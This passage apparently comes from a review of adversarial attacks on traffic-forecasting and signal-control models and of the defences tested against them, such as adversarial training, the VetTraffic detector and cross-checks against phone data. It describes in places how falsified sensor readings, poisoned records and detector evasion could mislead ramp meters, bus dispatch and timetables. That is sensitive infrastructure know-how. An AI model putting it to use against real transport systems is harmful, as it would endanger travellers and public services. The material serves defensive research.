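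Knowing how the controller worked hardly helped the attacker. In separate comparisons, a simple rule that required no such knowledge raised the average wait to 17.5 seconds, and an attacker with full access to the model, but still limited to making one approach's queues look longer, raised it to 17.0. Randomly exaggerating the queues raised it to only 9.8. The best attack was obvious here because the attacker controlled just two queue lengths and could only increase them. A forecasting model takes in thousands of readings that an attacker could raise or lower, so knowing the model is likely to matter more there.

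In a test where an attacker with full access could change the controller's inputs freely, the wait reached 56.4 seconds, longer than under the fixed plan. An attacker at the roadside could not make such changes.

### Ramp meters

Ramp meters are signals on freeway on-ramps that release cars a few at a time to prevent congestion on the freeway. In *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns*, Ghosh and Roy (2025) simulated a meter on one kilometre of freeway with separate modes for rain, light traffic and heavy traffic. A central controller identified the conditions from sensor data and sent the meter a command to set its mode. The attack interfered with that command.

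In one case, the meter stayed in light-traffic mode after it began to rain. The target freeway flow in that mode is 0.84 vehicles a second (3,024 an hour), compared with 0.72 (2,592 an hour) in rain mode. The meter let too many cars in, which caused congestion and left unsafe gaps between vehicles. In the other case, the attack switched the meter from heavy-traffic to light-traffic mode. The meter stopped releasing cars, and the freeway carried less traffic than it could have.

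A detector designed by Ghosh and Roy flagged the attacks after 8 and 50 seconds respectively. They measured density, flow and speed rather than drivers' delay, so their results aren't directly comparable with the waiting times in the signal studies.

The simulation did not include a forecasting model. If an operator used one to choose the mode in advance, a false forecast could presumably lead to the same wrong choice. The second case suggests, also by inference, that false congestion on the freeway might cause cars to be held on the ramp unnecessarily, with the queue spilling back onto city streets.

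### Buses and live dispatch

Buses in ordinary traffic slow down with the cars around them, so an operator can use road forecasts to predict when they will arrive and decide where to send spare vehicles. Road traffic doesn't slow a metro on its own tracks. There appears to be no published attack on metro passenger forecasts, and none is known on bus-arrival forecasts, so the effects on both have to be inferred.

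The number of buses a route needs is

$$\text{buses} = \frac{\text{round-trip time}}{\text{time between buses}}.$$

A bus route with a 60-minute round trip needs six buses to run one every ten minutes. If a false forecast puts the round trip at 80 minutes, the dispatcher will think the route needs eight buses and may take two from another route. Because the roads are actually clear, buses on the first route then come every seven and a half minutes, while passengers on the other route wait longer than they need to.

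A jam that the forecast missed would inconvenience passengers on the route itself. If the round trip took 80 minutes but the forecast showed 60, the dispatcher would keep six buses on the route, and the average gap between them would grow to more than 13 minutes. Signs and apps would also show arrival times that were too early.

These mistakes would probably be short-lived if the buses reported their positions, because a road-sensor attack would not change those reports. The dispatcher would soon see buses moving normally through a supposed jam or getting stuck on a supposedly clear road.

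Buses could also lose time if operators set signals using a false forecast. Most of the ten systems in the National Academies review could give buses priority, often through the controller at the junction rather than through a network-wide plan. Such a controller could still give priority to an approaching bus under a badly chosen plan, but it could do little for a bus stuck far back in a queue.

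### Forecasts of passenger numbers

Metro operators forecast how many people will enter and leave each station. *Passenger Flow Forecasting in Metro Transfer Station* describes using short-term forecasts to guide passengers to prevent dangerous crowding, and to match train capacity to demand. A forecast that was too low might leave an interchange with too few staff when a crowd arrived, while one that was too high might lead staff to close entrances or run extra trains unnecessarily.

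Metro passenger forecasts usually rely on different data from road forecasts. In Nanjing, according to *Adaptive Graph Learning with Persona-Aware Attribution for Event-Resilient Metro Passenger Flow Prediction*, the data come from fare gates, which record the station, time, ticket type and direction of every tap. Falsifying road sensor readings would not change this data. An attacker would need to access the fare system or send people through the gates, with one tap for each false entry.

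The gate data already contain missed taps, duplicate records and wrong timestamps. Operators therefore have a reason to check and clean the data, which might remove crude falsifications. Small ones could be harder to tell apart from ordinary errors.

The closest experiment is the attack by Ali and colleagues on crowd-flow forecasts, which used data from Beijing taxis rather than public transport. The most serious weaknesses appeared when an attacker could edit the model's inputs directly. In the journal version, *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack*, they conclude that the models are vulnerable but that the necessary changes are extremely hard to make physically, especially when the operator checks the inputs for consistency. A metro attacker limited to real taps would probably face a similar difficulty.

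*OhmicFlow* (2026) tested how much faulty inputs affect a model that forecasts transit passenger flows in extreme weather. The model relates flow to demand and impedance, much as Ohm's law relates current to voltage and resistance. Its inputs include expected wind, rain and travel times. Disturbing these inputs made the forecasts at most 2.30% worse.

Because this was a sensitivity test, it doesn't show that the model could resist an attacker looking for its weak points. In the single-sensor test by Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, calculated changes did far more damage than random noise. A similar comparison on a transit model would show whether its response to faulty inputs stays small when an attacker chooses them.

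Zhu and colleagues treat forecasting passenger demand as a separate task from forecasting road conditions, and mention urban rail only as a subject for future research. Their results for road speeds don't automatically apply to passenger numbers, even though both tasks can use graph convolution.

### Timetables and fleet plans

Timetables and vehicle purchases depend on averages and long-term estimates rather than the next hour's forecast. *Non-Stationary Time Series Model for Station Based Subway Ridership During Covid-19 Pandemic* (2022) notes that long-term ridership forecasts can come from conventional four-step demand modelling, which estimates how many trips people make, where they go, what kind of transport they use and which route they take. A false short-term traffic forecast would not normally affect these estimates.

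Corrupted records could matter more. Suppose a planner sets next season's bus timetable from the average round-trip time on 60 past weekdays, and the true time is always about 60 minutes. If false data add 20 minutes to the time recorded on one day, the average rises by 20 seconds and the timetable stays the same. If they add 20 minutes to the time recorded on every day, the average rises to about 80 minutes, and the route gets two unnecessary buses every weekday until the next timetable.

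Many planners would allow for bad days by using a high percentile of round-trip times instead of the average. One false day would hardly affect the 90th percentile, but seven false days out of 60 could determine it. An attacker would therefore have to falsify live data repeatedly or get into the archive, where one intrusion could alter months of records.

False passenger records could affect train services in a similar way. If 12,000 people use a line in its busiest hour and each train carries 1,000, the line needs 12 trains. If the records show only 10,800 passengers, a planner might schedule 11 trains, and each would be about 9% over capacity. Staff and passengers would notice the crowding, but changing a timetable or buying trains takes much longer than correcting a live forecast.

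Poisoned records could affect live forecasts as well. *OhmicFlow* points out that planners often estimate travel times during a coming disruption from similar past ones. There may be only a few such records, so falsifying one of them could do more harm than falsifying one from an ordinary day.

These examples show how poisoning could affect public transport, but no one appears to have published a test of it on timetables or passenger forecasts. Wang and colleagues expect poisoning attacks on transport systems to become more common, but they tested theirs on a model that detects lane changes. An attack on a timetable would also have to get past planners, who can compare electronic records with drivers' reports, manual counts and records from previous seasons.

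## How well the defences work

Developers can train a forecasting model to resist false readings, and operators can check the readings it receives. In tests, both approaches have greatly reduced the damage from some attacks, but they protect much less against attacks that differ from the ones the developers prepared for.

### Randomly dropping data in training

One simple defence hides part of the data at random during training, so that the model can't rely too heavily on any one sensor or link. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions against their diffusion attack, which lowers predicted speeds by falsifying the readings of a limited set of sensors. Dropout hides sensors' readings, DropNode removes sensors from the road graph, and DropEdge removes links. The table shows how far the attack moved the forecasts under each defence.

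| Average change, km/h | No defence | Dropout | DropNode | DropEdge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN, Los Angeles | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| T-GCN, Los Angeles | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| A3T-GCN, Los Angeles | 12.7 | 3.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| STGCN, Hong Kong | 23.3 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 25.8 |
| T-GCN, Hong Kong | 12.2 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| A3T-GCN, Hong Kong | 32.9 | 41.8 | 11.4 | 91.8 |

None of the three defences (dropout, DropNode and DropEdge) helped every model. Zhu and colleagues recommend dropout and conclude that the other two don't protect the forecasts, but their results don't clearly favour dropout over DropNode. They also tested a version of the attack that chooses sensors by PageRank. Across both versions, dropout and DropNode each reduced the attack's effect in 9 of 12 comparisons, and DropEdge reduced it in 6.

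Dropout reduced the attack's effect most for A3T-GCN in Los Angeles, by three quarters, but it also raised the model's RMSE without an attack from 6.4 to 16.0 km/h. The result was better for STGCN in Hong Kong, where dropout halved the attack's effect and slightly improved accuracy without an attack. Zhu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, so some of the differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

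Random dropping may protect so unevenly because it prepares a model for missing readings rather than the misleading ones an attacker supplies. A model that has learned to predict traffic without a sensor's readings may still rely on them when they are present.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares the model for misleading readings directly. In each round, developers attack the current model and then adjust its parameters to reduce the error on the attacked data. In symbols,

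$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the developer's.

Liu, Liu and Jiang tested defences on Graph WaveNet with the PEMS-BAY data. Attacks raised the undefended model's error from 2.03 to about 6.15 mph. After adversarial training on sensors chosen by their gradient score, the error under attack was about 2.45 mph, so this defence removed about 90% of the added error. Conventional adversarial training did nearly as well, at about 2.55 mph. A standard penalty on large weights failed to protect the model, even though large weights can amplify false readings.

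The test used ordinary PGD on sensors chosen at random or by their position in the graph. It did not include Liu, Liu and Jiang's own strongest attack, which had raised the undefended model's error to 6.47 mph, so the result doesn't show how the defence performs in the worst case.

The defence also raised the error without an attack, from 2.03 to 2.09 mph. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. Judged by average error alone, the defence pays off if attacks affect more than this share of forecasts:

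$$\frac{\text{error added normally}}{\text{error added normally}+\text{error saved under attack}}=\frac{0.065}{0.065+3.70}=1.7\%.$$

That is about six days a year. An operator might accept the trade-off even if attacks were much rarer, if a single one could do serious harm.

### Reinforced dynamic adversarial training

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liu introduced reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), which varies which sensors are attacked throughout training. Attacking 80% of the sensors made training unstable, although the researchers had expected that attacking more sensors would make the model more robust. Attacking 10% worked better, provided the selection kept changing. Always attacking the sensors with the most links, or the highest PageRank, gave weaker protection.

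RDAT uses a second neural network to choose the sensors. This network learns by trial and error, receiving a reward when its selection causes more error than a simpler rule's. Because the chosen sensors keep changing, the forecaster can lose its resistance to earlier attacks. To counter this, RDAT also trains the forecaster to match the predictions its previous version made from the true readings.

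The tests falsified the readings from 20% of sensors, twice the share used in training. The table shows the results, with errors in mph for PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4.

| MAE | No attack, no defence | No attack, RDAT | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary adversarial training | Attack, RDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.78 | 1.80 | 7.82 | 2.20 | 2.09 |
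| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 22.4 | 24.4 | 106.2 | 28.1 | 27.5 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.9 | 34.3 | 94.3 | 44.3 | 43.7 |
| ASTGCN, PeMS-D4 | 27.3 | 35.0 | 120.2 | 69.6 | 71.8 |

The attack chose sensors by gradient score, except in the STGCN row, where it used PageRank. For STGCN, the paper lists the same undefended errors for the gradient-score attack and another attack, so one set is probably a mistake.

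Both kinds of adversarial training greatly reduced the damage to all three models. RDAT's extra steps made little difference under attack. In every row, the gap between RDAT and ordinary adversarial training is smaller than the usual variation between runs of the ordinary method.

RDAT also raised the normal error much more for some models than for others. On PeMS-D4, the increase was 9% for Graph WaveNet, 23% for STGCN and 28% for ASTGCN. By the same calculation as before, ASTGCN would have to be under attack 14% of the time, or about 50 days a year, before RDAT reduced its average error. Liu, Zhang and Liu suggest that Graph WaveNet does better because it learns its own links and can give less weight to vulnerable sensors.

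The attacks in these tests took only a few steps. Zhang later found that the damage to traffic forecasts levels off only after several times as many steps, so a longer attack might worsen the trained models' forecasts more than the table shows.

### Faulty sensors and single-series forecasts

In *SAFER-predictor*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) use adversarial training mainly to protect forecasts from broken sensors, storage problems and bad weather. They train a model on normal traffic and then fine-tune it on worst-case changes to its inputs, a method they call sparse adversarial training. They derive an upper limit on the forecast error at certain noise levels and report that accuracy stays high under several kinds of disturbance.

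A model's resistance to faults is weak evidence that it will resist attacks, because calculated changes can do far more damage than random ones of the same size. Conversely, training a model to resist attacks may not help it handle faults. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2025) added adversarial training to a forecaster that combines graph convolution with attention. The training slightly reduced the effect of random noise but made no clear difference when 10% to 50% of the data were missing.

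Adversarial training also had little effect in a study of state-space models, which carry a compact summary of past data forward in time. The study, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), let the attacker make any change that didn't set off an alarm, instead of limiting the size of the changes. This is closer to the situation of someone who controls a real sensor.

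On traffic data from San Francisco, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 5% and raised the normal error by 6%. After this training, the model's error under attack was five times its normal error. The model forecasts each series separately, without a road graph, so it can't compare a suspicious reading with those from neighbouring roads. The result may therefore not apply to graph-based forecasters.

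Anand and Pappas also tried an attack that needs no gradients or copy of the model, but does need the true future values and the alarm threshold. It rescales the past readings by an amount that should keep the forecast error just below the threshold. Against the undefended model on the San Francisco data, it caused nearly four times the error of a gradient attack. Training a model only against gradient attacks might therefore leave it unprepared for a more damaging one.

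### Why protection may not carry over

The attacks used in most adversarial training push each reading in whichever direction increases the forecast error. The altered readings often don't resemble real traffic, so a model can learn to discount them without becoming much worse at forecasting normal conditions. A false slowdown is harder to discount because it resembles the start of a real jam.

Suppose a sensor's speed falls from 69 to 59 mph. If the slowdown is real, the speed will drop to 30 mph, and if it is false, traffic will keep moving at 68 mph. A model that can't tell the two apart, and that developers train to minimize squared error, will learn to predict the average:

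$$\text{forecast}=68p+30(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of false slowdowns among such cases in the training data. Without any false slowdowns, the forecast is 30 mph. If half are false, it is 49 mph, which is 19 mph too low when the slowdown is false and 19 mph too high when it is real. More training on false slowdowns would reduce the first error but increase the second. The model can avoid this trade-off only if other readings reveal which slowdowns are real.

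Zhang tested RDAT against an attack that imitates congestion on a five-sensor corridor. The table also includes models trained on that attack, with and without a detector.

| Corridor MAE, mph | No attack | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | Detector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
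| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 2.0 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.1 | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 4.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 5.9 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 3.8 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 4.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 6.5 | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |

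With the flow data from PeMS-D4 included, RDAT did worse than no defence in 5 of 15 settings. For example, it raised Graph WaveNet's error on PeMS-D4 from 61.5 to 77.2 vehicles per five minutes. But it reduced DCRNN's error by 14% to 27%, and it cut STTN's by half on PEMS-BAY and by 63% on PeMS-D4. Zhang's conclusion that RDAT is nearly useless against this attack is therefore too sweeping, although an operator couldn't have known in advance which models it would help.

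Training on the congestion-like attack itself worked much better on PEMS-BAY, where it at least halved the error for every model. On METR-LA, it hardly helped Graph WaveNet. Zhang describes METR-LA as the noisiest of the three datasets, and the noise may make false slowdowns harder to recognize.

Even this training didn't fully protect the models against a wider version of the same attack. Zhang trained them on attacks that falsified readings from the corridor and its immediate neighbours. When the attack reached sensors up to three links away, STGCN's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 13.7 to 34.8 mph.

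### A detector for suspicious readings

Zhang's detector, *VetTraffic*, looks for readings that clash with the surrounding traffic. It compares each reading with the average of the linked sensors, separately for the upstream and downstream directions:

$$r_i = x_i-\text{average reading of linked sensors}.$$

If a sensor reports 40 mph and its neighbours average 65, the difference is −25 mph. The detector also measures how abruptly the speed is changing, using the last three readings:

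$$\left|x_t-2x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}\right|.$$

For readings of 68, 66 and 58 mph, this gives 6, because the drop between readings grew from 2 to 8 mph. A small graph network uses these measurements to give each sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

An adapter uses the detector's score, the neighbours' average and the other measurements to adjust the forecaster's inputs, rather than deleting suspicious readings. Replacing a suspicious reading with its neighbours' average would discard real information after a false alarm, and would fail if the attacker had also falsified the neighbours' readings.

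Zhang added the detector to forecasters already trained on the congestion-like attack and left their parameters unchanged. The detector reduced the error further in 13 of 15 settings, made no difference in one, and increased the error by 0.9 mph in the other. The median reduction was about 12%, so the earlier training provided most of the protection on PEMS-BAY. In the freeway example, the detector raised the forecast from 53.9 to 60.3 mph, closer to the true speed of 68.1 mph.

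Large errors remained in several settings. With the detector, the corridor error on METR-LA was still 20 to 50 mph, depending on the model, which could easily make a forecast show a jam on a clear road. On PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet's error was 11.9 mph, about six times its normal level.

Zhang argues that detection handles unfamiliar attacks better than adversarial training does because it flags inconsistent traffic rather than one particular attack. The tests only partly support this. As the attack reached more sensors, the detector's advantage grew for Graph WaveNet on both PEMS-BAY and PeMS-D4, but for STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the error with the detector rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph, almost as steeply as without it.

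An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep its suspicion scores low. In Zhang's test on Graph WaveNet, this raised the error from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, compared with 14.2 mph for adversarial training alone. The defence still gave a lower error, but it lost about three quarters of its advantage.

In another test, the error rose from 5.1 to 23.8 as the attacker took more steps. Zhang takes the steady rise as a sign that the defence isn't merely hiding useful gradients from the attacker. The main results may also understate what a persistent attacker could do, since they come from attacks with half as many steps as the longest one in this test.

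The detector flagged 62% to 100% of attacks and none of the genuine slow traffic, which Zhang defined as the slowest quarter of normal data. On mostly clear freeways, that quarter may include a lot of mildly slow traffic and few crashes or sudden jams. Zhang acknowledges that a genuine event could resemble an attack and trigger a false alarm.

Even a low false-alarm rate could be a problem on a large network. The 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY produce 93,600 readings a day, so a rate of 0.1% per reading would cause about 94 false alarms a day. Testing the detector mainly on crashes and sudden closures would better show how often it flags accurate readings as false when drivers need them most.

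### Safeguards outside the model

Operators can compare road sensors with an independent source, such as location data from drivers' phones. If a sensor reports 30 mph while many phones on the same road are moving at 65 mph, the operator has reason to distrust it. To avoid this check, an attacker would have to falsify both sources consistently. The comparison is less useful at night or on quiet roads, when there are few phones to compare against. The studies of attacks on forecasting models haven't measured how much damage such a check would prevent.

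Checks against physical limits are easier to run but catch fewer attacks. An operator can reject readings and forecasts with negative speeds or speeds far above what the road allows. These checks would miss a false reading of 30 mph on a freeway, because real traffic often moves at that speed.

Attacks are harder to hide when the defender compares different measurements from the same sensor. The California data used by Lin and colleagues include flow, speed and occupancy, which is the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector. A lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour at 65 mph has about 23 vehicles per mile. At 30 mph, the same flow would require 50 vehicles per mile, so occupancy should roughly double. If an attacker changes only the speed, the three no longer agree. Someone who controls the whole sensor could change all three to match, so this check can't replace an independent source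 of data.

Once operators know that readings are false, they can switch to historical averages, which live attacks can't change. On PEMS-BAY, historical averages have an error of 2.88 mph. An undefended Graph WaveNet has a much larger error under attack, but an adversarially trained model has an error of only 2.1 to 2.5 mph under the simpler attacks. For a corridor under a congestion-like attack, though, historical averages would probably be better than any of Zhang's defended models except perhaps STTN.

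Switching to historical averages after a false alarm can make predictions much less accurate. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the historical average had four times STGCN's error when predicting traffic flow 15 minutes ahead. It also can't predict the effects of a crash. An attacker might set off alarms so that operators switch to historical averages just before a real disruption. Replacing only the affected sensors' data would limit the loss of accuracy, if operators could identify those sensors.

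Zhu and colleagues recommend physically protecting the most critical sensors and blocking their data if something looks wrong. This makes most sense against an attacker who can reach only one or a few sensors. It would probably do little to stop one who can falsify 10% of them, because attacking that many sensors at random usually does almost as much damage as choosing them carefully. The list of critical sensors also depends on the model's learned weights, so operators would need to check it again after each update.

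Zhu and colleagues recommend updating the prediction model frequently because their attack relies on many trials against an unchanged model. An update could make the attacker's earlier trials less useful, but operators would have to check the recent data for false readings before training on them.

Their advice on choosing a model is less reliable. They suggest recurrent models are generally more robust than those with attention, but in Zhang's tests the recurrent DCRNN was among the most vulnerable models, while the attention-based STTN was often among the least vulnerable. Operators are better off testing the specific models they are considering than choosing by type.

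### Keeping the road graph secret

Zhu and colleagues also advise operators not to publish the road graph, because knowing it can make an attack more efficient. Their PageRank rule, for example, uses the graph to choose sensors without querying the forecaster. Hiding the graph could make it harder for some attackers to choose their targets.

But the query-based attack, which Zhu and colleagues classify as needing only the forecaster's inputs and outputs, did more damage in Los Angeles. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the graph, because the attack used each sensor's number of links as the cost of attacking it. An attacker without the graph would have to estimate those costs.

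The graph may also be hard to hide. Many forecasting models build it from the distances between sensors, which an attacker could estimate from a road map and the sensors' locations. Links that a model learns in training would be harder to reconstruct, but an attacker may not need them, since Poudel and Li's surrogate attack worked without any road graph.

Keeping the graph private may slow some attackers, with little downside for the operator. It would not stop someone who can train a surrogate or repeatedly query the forecaster, so it can't replace protecting the sensors and checking their readings.
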